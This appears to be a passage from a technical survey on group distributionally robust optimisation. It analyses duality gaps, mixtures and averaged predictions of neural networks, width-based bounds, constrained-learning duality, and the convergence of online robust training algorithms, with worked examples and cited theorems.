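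In the $\tanh$ example, the first round has equal weights, and the oracle might return $\theta=2.76$. With $\eta=0.21$, the weight on group 1 rises to 0.6, and the best reply is $\theta=-2.84$, with losses of $-0.870$ and 1.080. Each model is bad for one group, but the mixture of the two already has a worst-case risk of 0.107. The retraining algorithm of Słowik and Bottou jumps between the same two valleys, and its latest model is always poor. Keeping the models from all the rounds makes the jumping useful, because models from the two valleys can then be mixed.

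### Boosting

Boosting combines many weak classifiers into one accurate classifier. Freund and Schapire describe it as a game of the same kind, in which every training example is its own group and the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. They assume a weak learning algorithm that, for any weights on the examples, finds a classifier with weighted error at most $\tfrac12-\gamma$, where $\gamma>0$.

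The max-min value is therefore at most $\tfrac12-\gamma$. If every available classifier gets at least one example wrong, each has a worst-case loss of 1, so the duality gap is at least $\tfrac12+\gamma$. But by the minimax theorem, some mixture misclassifies each example with probability at most $\tfrac12-\gamma$. For every example, the classifiers that get it right hold more than half of the probability, so a vote weighted by these probabilities classifies the whole training set correctly. With 1,000 examples and $\gamma=0.1$, the procedure above produces a mixture whose weighted vote classifies every example correctly after 346 rounds.

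### How much the oracle assumes

The weak learner in boosting only has to find a classifier that does somewhat better than chance. Robust training can also use models that aren't optimal, because the first inequality in the chain doesn't depend on the oracle's quality. If training reaches a loss of 0.2 under every weighting used, the mixture's worst-case risk on the training data is at most $0.2+r_T$, even if a lower loss is possible. Averaging the recorded losses for each group also gives that risk directly. The oracle is needed only for the claim that the mixture is close to optimal.

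That claim requires the oracle to come close to the global minimum of a nonconvex loss repeatedly. In the second round of the $\tanh$ example, gradient descent that starts from the previous model settles at $\theta=2.65$. The weighted loss there is 0.298, compared with $-0.090$ at $\theta=-2.84$, so $\delta$ is 0.39 in that round. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee for network training and assume that stochastic gradient descent is a good enough oracle.

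Diana and colleagues have an exact oracle for linear regression, because weighted least squares is a convex problem. For classification error, they train on a surrogate such as the logistic loss and call the method a "principled heuristic". The theorem still applies to the logistic loss, but not to the error rates they report.

A weak oracle can also make the algorithm seem closer to a saddle point than it is. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) builds on an algorithm that minimises classification error subject to fairness constraints. In each round, a learner trains on reweighted examples, and an auditor then raises the weights of the most violated constraints. The algorithm stops when the saddle-point gap falls below a threshold. If the learner misses the lowest attainable loss, the computed gap is too small, and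 the algorithm may stop too early.

### The guarantee is about the average draw

In the $\tanh$ example, any single model drawn from the mixture gives one group a loss of 1.075, which is worse than the 0.762 of the best single model. If an organisation draws one model and uses it for everybody, that group has this loss for as long as the model is in service. Drawing a new model for every prediction reduces the average loss to 0.104 for both groups, but two identical people may then receive different answers. An adversary who can see the drawn model before choosing the distribution can always force a loss of 1.075.

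Mixing does not make importance weighting work either. As shown in the proof of the $m$-model bound, every model in an optimal mixture minimises the loss on the least favourable distribution. Training on that distribution may return any one of these models, and we can't tell from the training loss in what proportions to mix them.

Even the linearity fails if the data depend on the mixture. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian, 2024) considers applicants who alter their features to get a favourable decision. If the applicants know only the probabilities, they adapt to the mixture as a whole. Changing the probabilities then changes the data on which each classifier is judged, and the expected loss is in general not even convex. In the paper, the learner therefore draws a classifier and publishes it before the applicants respond, so each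 classifier has a fixed error rate on each group and the expected error is again linear in the probabilities. The oracle in the experiments is a heuristic that fits a linear classifier and then shifts its boundary to allow for manipulation.

### Averaging predictions instead of drawing models

When the loss is convex in the outputs, one can avoid the random draw by averaging the models' predictions. By Jensen's inequality,

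$$\ell\!\left(\sum_i p_i f_{\theta_i}(x),\,y\right)\le\sum_i p_i\,\ell\big(f_{\theta_i}(x),y\big)$$

for every example, so the averaged predictor's loss on each group is no higher than the expected loss of a random draw. Chen and colleagues use this to obtain a single deterministic predictor with the same guarantee. It covers cross-entropy and squared error but not classification error. With two classes, a majority vote errs on an example only if at least half of the models do, so its error rate on a group can be up to twice the average.

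Chen and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits that they corrupted in four ways, and the adversary chose the weight on each corruption. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units for 50 rounds, and repeated the experiment with four sets of corruptions. The results below are for the better of their two ways of training on weighted corruptions.

| Set of corruptions | Worst-case loss of a random draw | Worst-case loss of averaged predictions |
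|---|---|---|
| Background | 1.31 | 0.34 |
| Shrink | 1.30 | 0.28 |
| Pixel | 1.25 | 0.19 |
| Mixed | 1.25 | 0.33 |

The method also had a lower worst-case loss than training with fixed equal weights. But the theorem explains little of the difference between the two columns, since it guarantees only that averaging does not make the loss worse. With four corruptions and 50 rounds, its regret term is 0.24 even for losses between 0 and 1, and these losses are larger than 1. The comparison also doesn't show whether one well-trained network could have matched the average of 50.

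Averaging the parameters has no such justification. Jensen's inequality would then require the loss to be convex in the parameters, and Gidel and colleagues point out that this is generally not true of neural networks. In the two-layer network with score $ab$, averaging the parameter settings $a=b=2$ and $a=b=-2$ raises the loss from 0.018 to 0.693, while averaging their predictions leaves it unchanged. In the $\tanh$ example, averaging the two models' parameters gives $\theta=0$ and raises the worst-case risk from 0.104 to 0.762.

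Averaged predictions require storing and running every network in the mixture, and Gidel and colleagues consider distributions over network weights impractical for this kind of game. A linear programme can reduce the number of networks after training. It takes the recorded losses, a table with $T$ rows and $m$ columns, and finds the probabilities that minimise the worst-case expected loss. By the $m$-model bound, at most four of the 50 digit networks need a positive probability, and the worst-case training loss of a random draw does not rise. The averaged predictions could still get worse, because most of their advantage in the experiment came from combining many networks.

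There is no general way to turn the mixture into a single, equally robust model from the original class, because in games with a gap no such model exists. Chen and colleagues also prove that finding a single approximately robust solution is NP-hard in general, even with an oracle that solves every weighted problem exactly. Their proof concerns selecting a fixed number of items from a list, so neural networks could still be easier, for instance because a wider network can contain several smaller ones.

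## Why might a single large neural network come close to a saddle point?

When the loss is convex in the outputs, averaging the predictions of several networks does at least as well as drawing one of them at random. A wide neural network can hold several narrower ones side by side and compute that average, so a single network can replace the random mixture.

### A bound from convexity in the outputs

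Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the output of the network with parameters $\theta$ on input $x$, and suppose the loss is convex in this output and $M$-Lipschitz, meaning that changing the output by $d$ changes the loss by at most $Md$. Two-class cross-entropy has $M=1$ if the output is a score $s$, because the slope of $\ln(1+e^{-s})$ lies between $-1$ and $0$. If the output is a probability $p$, no finite $M$ works, because $-\ln p$ becomes arbitrarily steep as $p$ approaches $0$.

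The other assumption concerns the class of networks. For any average $\bar f=\sum_i p_i f_{\theta_i}$ of networks in the class, some single network $f_\theta$ in the class must match $\bar f$ to accuracy $\nu$ under every permitted distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\,|f_\theta(x)-\bar f(x)|\le\nu\quad\text{for every }Q\in\mathcal{Q}.$$

A bound on the duality gap then follows in a few lines from standard facts. Let $v$ be the max-min value. In group DRO with continuous losses and bounded parameters, some mixture of at most $m$ networks has an expected loss of at most $v$ on every $Q$. By Jensen's inequality, the average $\bar f$ of their predictions also has a loss of at most $v$ on every $Q$. For the network that matches $\bar f$, this gives

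$$L(\theta,Q)\le L(\bar f,Q)+M\nu\le v+M\nu\quad\text{for every }Q\in\mathcal{Q}.$$

The min-max value is therefore at most $v+M\nu$, and so

$$\Delta\le M\nu.$$

This proof needs to consider only averages of at most $m$ networks. For larger uncertainty sets, the same steps work if a minimax theorem holds for mixtures of networks.

The bound also gives an approximate saddle point. Let $\theta^*$ be a robust model and $Q^*$ a least favourable distribution. The loss $L(\theta^*,Q^*)$ is at least $v$, the lowest loss that any network reaches on $Q^*$, and at most $v+\Delta$, the worst-case risk of $\theta^*$. Therefore neither player can gain more than $\Delta$ by changing only its own choice, which makes the pair an $M\nu$-saddle point.

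The $\tanh$ example shows why the loss has to be convex in the outputs. If we treat $\theta$ itself as the model's output, every average of two models is another model, so $\nu=0$. The duality gap is still 0.657 because the loss is not convex in $\theta$.

### Exact averages at the price of width

A network with one hidden layer multiplies the values of its hidden units by output weights and adds up the results. To average $m$ such networks of width $n$ with weights $p_i$, one can place all their hidden units in a single layer of width $mn$ and multiply the output weights of network $i$ by $p_i$. Deeper networks can be combined the same way if the connections between them have weight zero. The combined network computes the average exactly, and if the original parameters all lie between $-R$ and $R$, so do the new ones.

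Let $v_n$ be the max-min value for networks of width $n$, and $V_n$ the min-max value. Some mixture of $m$ networks of width $n$ has a worst-case risk of $v_n$, and the combined network does at least as well, so $V_{mn}\le v_n$. Subtracting $v_{mn}$ from both sides gives a second bound, again a short derivation from standard facts:

$$\Delta_{mn}=V_{mn}-v_{mn}\le v_n-v_{mn}.$$

The gap of the wider class is at most the fall in the max-min loss when the width grows from $n$ to $mn$. If the extra width barely lowers the loss under the least favourable distribution, the wider class has almost no gap.

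In the three-group example, where one hidden unit has to fit three targets, an equal mixture of two networks has an expected loss of 0.5 on every group. Placing both hidden units in one network and halving the output weights lowers the loss to 0.25 on every group. Restoring the original output weights lowers the loss to zero, because the two units together can represent all three targets. The bound is loose in this case, since it allows a gap of 0.5 at width two, where the actual gap is zero.

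A wider network can imitate a narrower one by setting some weights to zero, so $v_n$ never rises with width. It cannot fall below zero either if the loss is non-negative. Adding the bound over successive widths gives

$$\Delta_{mn}+\Delta_{m^2n}+\dots+\Delta_{m^Kn}\le v_n-v_{m^Kn}\le v_n.$$

Suppose there are four groups and networks of width 64 have a max-min loss of 0.4. The gaps at widths 256, 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 then add up to at most 0.4, so at least one of them is no larger than 0.1. As the width grows without limit, $v_n$ settles down and the gap tends to zero, even if the networks cannot approximate every function. The derivation does not say how fast this happens. (Networks that interpolate have a small gap for a simpler reason, since their min-max value is itself close to zero.)

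### When both players choose networks

Gidel and colleagues prove a related theorem for games in which each player chooses a neural network. They want to explain a practice in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. People get good results there with a single network on each side, although the payoff has no convexity in the parameters. The proof has three steps:

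1. Each player may use averages of its models. For a network that computes a function, this means averaging the outputs, and for one that generates a distribution it means mixing distributions. If the payoff is convex-concave in the models and the sets of models are compact, Sion's theorem shows that the enlarged game has a value.
2. A small average is nearly as good as the optimal one. If one draws $K$ models at random from the optimal average, their plain average comes within $\varepsilon$ of the value against every opponent once $K$ exceeds $4D^2p/\varepsilon^2$ times a logarithmic factor. Here $D$ is the largest change in the payoff that a player can cause, and $p$ is the number of parameters in each network. This step requires the payoff to be linear in each player's model.
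3. One larger network replaces the small average. For functions, a network with $Kp$ parameters does this exactly, whatever its activation function. For generated distributions, Gidel and colleagues need rectified linear units and a one-dimensional random input, and the match has an error of up to $1/R$ in total variation, where $R$ bounds the parameters.

By the theorem, some pair of networks with $p$ parameters each has a saddle point gap of at most $\varepsilon$, as long as only smaller networks count as alternatives. If a player generates a distribution, there is an additional error proportional to $1/R$. The number of parameters in an alternative can be of order $\varepsilon\sqrt p/D$ divided by the square root of a logarithm. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and all the other constants equal to 1, the guarantee covers alternatives with about 15 parameters when the networks have a million parameters,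 and about 420 when they have a billion.

Gidel and colleagues also trained a pair of small networks on Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players divide equal armies among battlefields. A best reply gained less and less against these networks as training went on. The theorem does not cover this result, because the networks had a random input with 16 dimensions.

In group DRO, only the learner's side needs such an argument, because the loss is already linear in the adversary's weights. The learner's loss need only be convex in the outputs, and the argument uses $m$ networks instead of $K$. With four groups ($m = 4$), a network can therefore match networks a quarter as wide, which is a far better ratio than a million parameters to 15.

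However, a comparison with smaller networks does not bound the duality gap of the large class, because neither the inequality $V_{mn}\le v_n$ nor the theorem of Gidel and colleagues shows how much better a large network could do if it knew the distribution in advance. The difference $v_n-v_{mn}$ in the width bound measures that advantage.

The second step also gives an explicit rate if we sample hidden units instead of whole networks, an idea that goes back to Bernard Maurey. Suppose each network has one hidden layer of $n$ rectified linear units, and inputs have length at most $X$. Define a unit's size as the length of its incoming weight vector times the absolute value of its output weight, and suppose the sizes in each network add up to at most $C$. An average of such networks also has total size at most $C$, but it may have far more than $n$ units.

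Draw $n$ units from the average with probabilities proportional to their sizes, and rescale them to equal sizes with the same total. The new network belongs to the class, and its expected output is that of the average. At each input, the variance of its output is at most $C^2X^2/n$. If one adds up the mean squared errors over the $m$ groups, their expected sum is at most $mC^2X^2/n$, so at least one draw has an error no larger than that on every group. Therefore

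$$\nu\le CX\sqrt{\frac mn},\qquad \Delta\le MCX\sqrt{\frac mn}.$$

With four groups, $M=1$ and $CX=10$, the bound on the gap is 0.2 for 10,000 hidden units and 0.02 for a million.

### Limits on several losses at once

A closely related body of theory comes from constrained learning, where one minimises the expected loss on one distribution while keeping the losses on others below fixed limits:

$$\min_\theta L_0(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_i(\theta)\le c_i,\quad i=1,\dots,m.$$

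The Lagrangian attaches a price $\lambda_i\ge0$ to each limit, and the dual problem looks for the prices that maximise

$$\min_\theta\Big\{L_0(\theta)+\sum_i\lambda_i\big(L_i(\theta)-c_i\big)\Big\}.$$

The Lagrange multipliers correspond to the adversary's weights, but they need not add up to one. The duality gap is the difference between the values of the constrained problem and its dual. Because the minimum is taken over networks, this is the kind of gap that determines whether a saddle point exists.

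Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, bound this gap by the richness of the class of networks. They assume that the losses lie between 0 and $B$ and are $M$-Lipschitz in the outputs. For every average of networks, and every limit of such averages, the class must contain a network that matches it to accuracy $\nu$ under each of the distributions. Some network must also satisfy every limit with at least $M\nu+\xi$ to spare, for some $\xi>0$. If the losses are convex in the outputs, the duality gap is then at most

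$$(1+\lVert\tilde\lambda\rVert_1)\,M\nu,$$

where $\tilde\lambda$ contains the optimal prices after all the limits have been tightened by $M\nu$. The sum of these prices is at most $B/\xi$.

With $B=1$ and $\xi=0.05$, the Lagrange multipliers can total as much as 20, so the bound is $21M\nu$. For $M=1$ and $\nu=0.01$, that is 0.21, compared with 0.01 in group DRO. The group DRO bound is smaller because the adversary's weights add up to one and the network has no separate objective to match. In practice, the multipliers may be much smaller than the worst case. Chamon and colleagues trained an image classifier under a limit on its loss on attacked images. The multiplier rose above 200 early in training but ended between 0 and 0.5. If the final value was close to optimal, the factor in front of $M\nu$ was at most about 1.5.

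Estimating the loss from a finite training sample adds another error. Chamon and colleagues assume that, with high probability, the average loss on the sample is within $\zeta$ of the true expected loss for every network in the class at once. The value of the dual problem computed from the sample then differs from the true constrained optimum by at most $(1+\Lambda)(M\nu+\zeta)$, where $\Lambda$ is the largest sum of Lagrange multipliers among three versions of the dual problem. For the usual complexity measures, $\zeta$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the size of the smallest sample. A richer class has a smaller $\nu$ but usually a larger $\zeta$.

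For the assumption about averages to give a meaningful bound, a class of networks of fixed size needs some limit on its weights or outputs. If the output weights can grow without limit, doubling them doubles the mismatch between an average and the closest network, so no finite $\nu$ works for all averages unless the class can match every one of them arbitrarily well. Universal approximation theorems do not remove this difficulty, because they apply to a fixed target function and a network that can grow.

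### From near-optimal values to near-optimal networks

Neither an exact saddle point nor a small duality gap guarantees that retraining on the least favourable distribution will produce a robust model. Chamon and colleagues warn that their algorithm can estimate the optimal value well even when the last network it produces is neither near-optimal nor close to satisfying the limits.

The size of the problem in group DRO follows from another short calculation. Suppose the model-builder may use any average of networks, and let $\bar f$ and $\bar Q$ be a saddle point of this enlarged game, where $\bar Q$ gives weight $q_g$ to group $g$. Assume also that the loss has a curvature of at least $\alpha>0$ in the output. Since $\bar f$ minimises the loss on $\bar Q$ over a convex set of functions, every network $f$ satisfies

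$$L(f,\bar Q)\ge L(\bar f,\bar Q)+\frac\alpha2\,\mathbb{E}_{\bar Q}\big[(f-\bar f)^2\big].$$

Now train a network $\hat f$ on $\bar Q$ until it reaches the lowest loss in its class. Since some network matches $\bar f$ to accuracy $\nu$, the loss of $\hat f$ on $\bar Q$ is at most $L(\bar f,\bar Q)+M\nu$. The mean squared difference between $\hat f$ and $\bar f$ under $\bar Q$ is therefore at most $2M\nu/\alpha$. Within group $g$ it can be larger by a factor of $1/q_g$, so

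$$L_g(\hat f)\le L_g(\bar f)+M\sqrt{\frac{2M\nu}{\alpha\,q_g}}.$$

For cross-entropy with scores between $-2$ and 2, the curvature is at least 0.1. With $M=1$, $\nu=0.001$ and a weight of 0.2 on the group, the duality gap is at most 0.001, but the retrained network's loss on that group may exceed $\bar f$'s by as much as 0.32. Making $\nu$ a hundred times smaller reduces this bound only to 0.032. The formula gives no guarantee for a group with zero weight.

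Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, prove a theorem of this kind for constrained learning. It applies to every network that minimises the Lagrangian at the optimal prices, whereas Chamon and colleagues only show that at least one minimiser nearly satisfies the limits. The theorem needs these assumptions:

- All the losses are convex, $M$-Lipschitz and $\beta$-smooth as functions of the predictions, and the objective has a curvature of at least $\alpha$.
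- For every function in a convex, compact set that contains the networks, some network comes within $\nu$ in root mean square.
- Some function satisfies all the limits strictly, and has lower constraint losses than the minimisers under study.
- At the optimal function, the gradients of the constraint losses are linearly independent, and a constant $\sigma>0$ measures by how much.

Let $\lambda^*$ be the optimal prices for the networks and $\Lambda$ the larger of the two price totals for the networks and for the convex set. Each constraint loss of the minimising network then differs from that of the optimal function by at most

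$$M\left[1+\frac{M\beta}{\sigma\alpha}(1+\Lambda)\right]\sqrt{\frac{2mM\nu\,(1+\lVert\lambda^*\rVert_1)}{\alpha}}.$$

The error in the objective is at most this amount multiplied by $\lVert\lambda^*\rVert_1$, plus terms proportional to $\nu$.

The theorem again involves both the square root of $\nu$ and the curvature. For cross-entropy, the curvature with respect to the score becomes tiny for confident predictions, falling from 0.0066 at a score of 5 to 0.000045 at a score of 10. The theorem may therefore guarantee very little for a network that fits its training data confidently, even if $\nu$ is small.

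Elenter and colleagues also ran an experiment on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. They limited how much a two-layer network's predictions could change when the recorded gender or race changed. In one run, the network violated at least one limit in 85 per cent of the iterations after accuracy had settled. The last network's violations were never far from those of a network drawn at random from the run, and they shrank by up to a factor of ten as capacity increased. This agrees with the theorem, but Elenter and colleagues varied capacity by projecting the data onto fewer dimensions, so the lower-capacity models also had less information about each defendant.

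### Nonconvex losses and stitched functions

Chamon and colleagues also prove that the gap can vanish over a large set of functions when the loss is not convex in the outputs. Suppose one classifier makes no mistakes on group 1 and errs on 40 per cent of group 2, and another does the reverse. Jensen's inequality does not apply to error rates, but one can divide the inputs into two regions so that each contains half of each classifier's errors. Using the first classifier in one region and the second in the other gives an error rate of 20 per cent on both groups, the same as choosing between the classifiers at random with equal probability.

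A theorem by Lyapunov guarantees that such a division exists if no single input has positive probability. Chamon and colleagues assume that this condition holds for the inputs with each label, and that there are finitely many labels. They also require the set of functions to be decomposable, meaning that it contains every function that equals one member of the set on some measurable set of inputs and another member everywhere else.

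*Strong Duality in Risk-Constrained Nonconvex Functional Programming* (Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis, 2022) extends this idea to limits on risk measures, such as the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases. Many of these measures are worst cases over reweighted distributions, so the adversary may have infinitely many weights to choose. In the paper's setting, the data have two parts, and the adversary can reweight only according to the first. Given the first part, no single value of the second can have positive probability. The model-builder can then combine functions by using different ones for different values of the second part, which the adversary cannot target. If the adversary could reweight every input freely, it would concentrate on the places where the combined function fails.

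Ordinary networks fit these conditions poorly. Bounding the weights also bounds the steepness of the networks and all their averages, so they cannot jump between two classifiers along arbitrary boundaries. A finite training set also gives every example positive probability. Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis relax decomposability to cover continuous functions and some networks of fixed size that can approximate any function in the relevant space. A rectified linear network of fixed size cannot do this because it has a limited number of linear pieces. Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis consider strong duality unlikely for finite-dimensional nonconvex problems in general.

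Stitching is unnecessary for cross-entropy because the loss is convex in the network's outputs. The existing results for classification error cover functions that are very different from the networks people train.

### Accuracy where the adversary looks

A network that matches an average well on typical data may match it badly on a rare group. In the waterbird dataset, about one in 86 training images shows a waterbird on land. If the average mismatch over the training set is 0.001, the mismatch on that group can be as high as 0.086, which is the relevant figure when the adversary puts all its weight on the group. More generally, if the adversary can make an example at most $\gamma$ times as common as it is in the data, then $\nu$ is at most $\gamma$ times the average mismatch.

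Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026), in *Everywhere Learning*, study the extreme case, where the loss must stay below a limit on almost every example. The Lagrange multipliers form a function $\lambda(z)$ that reweights the data distribution to concentrate it on the examples where the limit is hardest to meet. For neural networks and other nonconvex classes, they show that the duality gap remains small if the class can closely approximate averages of its members. To estimate the dual value from a sample, they also need a bound on $\lambda(z)$. If $\lambda(z)$ never exceeds $\gamma$, the estimation error is at most $2\zeta_0+\gamma\zeta$, where $\zeta_0$ and $\zeta$ are the sampling errors of the objective and of the constrained loss.

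One of their examples shows what can go wrong otherwise. The task is to choose a number $\theta$ as close to 1 as possible, subject to $\theta\le x$ for almost every $x$ that can occur between 0 and 1. The correct answer is $\theta=0$, and all the adversary's weight lies on the point $x=0$. Solving the problem with a sample of size $N$ gives the smallest value in the sample. If $x$ is uniformly distributed, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, but if values near zero are extremely rare, it may shrink only in proportion to $1/\log N$. The problem has no duality gap and involves no neural network, so a richer class would not help.

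Boero and colleagues recommend capping $\lambda(z)$ at a chosen $\gamma$, which makes the sampling error manageable. The cap relaxes the problem by allowing violations of the limit at a penalty of $\gamma$ per unit, so some rare examples may exceed the limit in the solution.

The width bound does not have the same accuracy problem, because the combined network matches the average exactly on every input. But $v_n$ and $v_{mn}$ refer to the least favourable mixture of groups, which may consist mostly of rare ones. Extra width may keep reducing the loss on that mixture long after it has stopped reducing the ordinary average loss.

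### Penalties, early stopping and training

Practitioners usually constrain a network beyond their choice of architecture, often by penalising the sum of its squared weights. A network that combines $m$ others contains all their hidden weights, so all of those weights add to its penalty.

Rescaling solves this problem for networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged. When the scaling is chosen to minimise the penalty, each unit's penalty is proportional to the product of the lengths of its incoming and outgoing weight vectors, so multiplying the output of network $i$ by $p_i$ also multiplies its penalty by $p_i$. The combined network then has a penalty no higher than the average of the separate networks' penalties, and the width bound also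 holds for the penalised loss.

With three layers of weights and no biases, the penalty falls only to $p_i^{2/3}$ of its original value. An equal combination of four networks can therefore have a penalty 59 per cent higher than their average, and the excess grows with depth. A strong penalty may outweigh the benefit of combining the networks, and a duality gap can then reappear at a width where the unpenalised class has almost none. In the framework of Chamon and colleagues, a hard limit on the weights becomes part of the definition of the class. Their bound still applies, but with the $\nu$ of the restricted class, which may be much larger than that of the full architecture.

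Early stopping restricts the networks in a way that is harder to analyse, because the networks that training can reach in ten passes through the data depend on the starting point and the step size. Training may be able to reach two networks but no network that matches their average. None of these theorems covers a class of networks defined by how they were trained.

The value of $\nu$ for a particular network is also hard to establish, as Elenter and colleagues acknowledge. Even a very small $\nu$ only means that the class contains a nearly robust network. The combined network in the width argument consists of blocks with no connections between them, and the argument doesn't show that gradient descent would find that arrangement or an equally good one.

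## Does training reach such a point?

Whether training reaches a nearly robust model depends on how the loss curves near that model and on how fast the adversary moves.

### The online algorithm for group DRO

In the repeated game of Chen and colleagues, the learner trains a whole model for every choice of group weights. Sagawa and colleagues update both players after every example instead. Each iteration starts from the current model $\theta$ and group weights $q$ and has four steps:

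1. Pick one of the $m$ groups at random, with equal probabilities, and draw an example $z$ from it. Call the group $g$.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q\,\ell(\theta;z))$, where $\eta_q$ is the adversary's step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Replace $\theta$ by $\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla\ell(\theta;z)$, using the new weight.

Suppose four groups have equal weights, $\eta_q=0.1$, and the example has a loss of 2. Step 2 raises the weight of the example's group from 0.25 to 0.305. After step 3, that group's weight is 0.289 and the other three have 0.237 each. A group whose loss stays high gains weight exponentially, and step 4 moves the model further for each of its examples.

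In practice, Sagawa and colleagues use small batches of examples and add momentum to the model's steps. The running time differs from that of ordinary stochastic gradient descent by less than 5 per cent, because almost all the computation goes into losses and gradients. They found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the group with the worst average loss at every iteration, was unstable in some settings. The exponential update instead shifts the group weights gradually.

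For convex losses they prove a guarantee. Let the loss lie between 0 and $B_\ell$, let its gradient have length at most $B_\nabla$, and let the parameters form a convex set in which no vector is longer than $B_\Theta$. With suitable step sizes, the average $\bar\theta$ of the models from $T$ iterations has an expected excess worst-case risk of at most

$$2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\ln m)}{T}}.$$

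With four groups and all three constants equal to 1, the bound reaches 0.1 after about 153,000 iterations and 0.01 after about 15 million. Sagawa and colleagues derive the bound from a theorem in the stochastic optimisation literature that is stronger than they need. The theorem bounds the saddle point gap of the pair $(\bar\theta, \bar q)$, where $\bar q$ is the average of the weights, so in the convex case the algorithm also finds a nearly least favourable distribution.

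### Why averaging fails for networks

A sketch of the argument, which ignores the noise from sampling, shows where it needs convexity. Let $R_q$ and $R_\theta$ be the average regrets per iteration of the adversary and the model. Then

$$\begin{aligned}\max_q L(\bar\theta,q)&\le\max_q\frac1T\sum_tL(\theta_t,q)\\&\le\frac1T\sum_tL(\theta_t,q_t)+R_q\\&\le\min_\theta L(\theta,\bar q)+R_\theta+R_q.\end{aligned}$$

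The first line follows from Jensen's inequality, applied to the parameters. The second holds for any loss, because the adversary's problem is linear. The third is true by definition of $R_\theta$, but only convexity makes $R_\theta$ small. A convex loss lies above its tangents, so the gradient at the current model limits how much better any other model can be.

Only the second line still holds for a neural network. As in the repeated game, it applies to a network drawn at random from the whole training run, but not to the last network or the network with averaged parameters. When Sagawa and colleagues compare methods, they keep the network from the epoch (pass through the data) with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. This is a reasonable way to choose a network, but the theorem doesn't cover the network it selects.

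### Spiralling in, circling and spiralling out

What happens close to a robust model can be worked out for two groups and one parameter. Suppose both groups have the same loss at $\theta^*$, and weights $q^*$ and $1-q^*$, both positive, make the slopes cancel. Write $u=\theta-\theta^*$ and $r=q-q^*$ for small deviations, $c$ for the curvature of the weighted loss at $\theta^*$, and $d\neq0$ for the difference between the two groups' slopes. With very small steps, the algorithm follows

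$$\frac{du}{dt}=-c\,u-d\,r,\qquad \frac{dr}{dt}=\eta\,q^*(1-q^*)\,d\,u,$$

where $\eta$ is the adversary's step size divided by the model's. The two eigenvalues of this system add up to $-c$ and have a positive product. The deviations therefore die out if $c$ is positive and grow if $c$ is negative.

The two-parabola example has curvature $c=2$, so training spirals into $\theta=0.75$. With the linear losses $\theta$ and $1-\theta$, the curvature is zero, and the model and the weights circle the saddle point without approaching it. Their average over a full circle is exactly the saddle point, which is why the convex guarantee applies to the average model rather than the last one.

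In the $\tanh$ example, $c=-0.62$, and training moves away from the robust model $\theta=0$ however close it starts. A faster adversary does not prevent this, because $\eta$ does not affect the sum of the eigenvalues. The online algorithm can settle at a robust model of this simple kind only if the model is a local minimum, or very nearly one, under the weights that make it stationary.

Training never settles at the robust model, but the saved checkpoint with the lowest worst-case loss can still be nearly optimal. With small steps, $\theta$ keeps swinging from one side of zero to the other and passes close to the robust model each time. This relies on $\theta$ being a single parameter, since a path through millions of dimensions can go around the robust model.

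### What theorems without convexity deliver

Another approach is to descend the worst-case risk itself, with the adversary always giving its best reply. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization*, analyse this for divergence-based DRO in which the adversary pays a price $\lambda$ for moving away from the data distribution $P$:

$$\Psi(\theta)=\max_Q\{L(\theta,Q)-\lambda D_\phi(Q,P)\}=\min_s\left\{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\phi^*\!\left(\frac{\ell(\theta;z)-s}{\lambda}\right)\right]+s\right\}.$$

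Here $\phi^*(t)=\max_a\{at-\phi(a)\}$ is the convex conjugate of $\phi$. The second equality follows from duality for the inner maximum with the model held fixed. It turns the problem into an ordinary minimisation over $\theta$ and one extra number $s$.

The minimisation is difficult because, with the $\chi^2$ divergence, the adversary's weight on an example rises linearly with the example's loss once that loss passes a threshold. Both the curvature of the objective and the noise in its gradient can therefore grow without limit. But Jin and colleagues show that both can be bounded in terms of the size of the true gradient, so they use momentum and normalise the gradient to give every step a fixed length.

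One analysis assumes that the loss is smooth and Lipschitz in $\theta$ and that $\phi^*$ is smooth. These assumptions cover the $\chi^2$ divergence but not the plain Kullback-Leibler divergence, whose conjugate is an exponential. The method finds a model with $\lVert\nabla\Psi(\theta)\rVert\le\varepsilon$ using on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ example gradients, which is also the best possible order for ordinary smooth nonconvex problems with noisy gradients. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore multiplies the number of gradients by 16. Under stronger smoothness assumptions, methods that reuse earlier gradients to cancel noise can reduce this to order $\varepsilon^{-3}$, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number by 8.

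Let $Q_\theta$ be the adversary's best reply to $\theta$ in the penalised game. By definition, the pair $(\theta, Q_\theta)$ satisfies the adversary's half of the saddle-point condition. The other half is more demanding, because it requires $\theta$ to minimise $L(\cdot, Q_\theta)$ over all models. Training gives only a small gradient of $\Psi$ at $\theta$, which equals the gradient of $L(\theta, Q_\theta)$ with $Q_\theta$ held fixed. Even a zero gradient would not be enough, since in the $\tanh$ example the gradient is zero at a local maximum.

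A small gradient does not guarantee that the worst-case risk is nearly optimal either. At $\theta=2$ in the same example, the worst-case risk has a slope of only 0.05 but is 0.27 above its minimum. If the loss were convex and all models were within distance $D$ of each other, a gradient of length $\varepsilon$ would put the loss on $Q_\theta$ within $\varepsilon D$ of its minimum. This bound does not hold in general for nonconvex losses.

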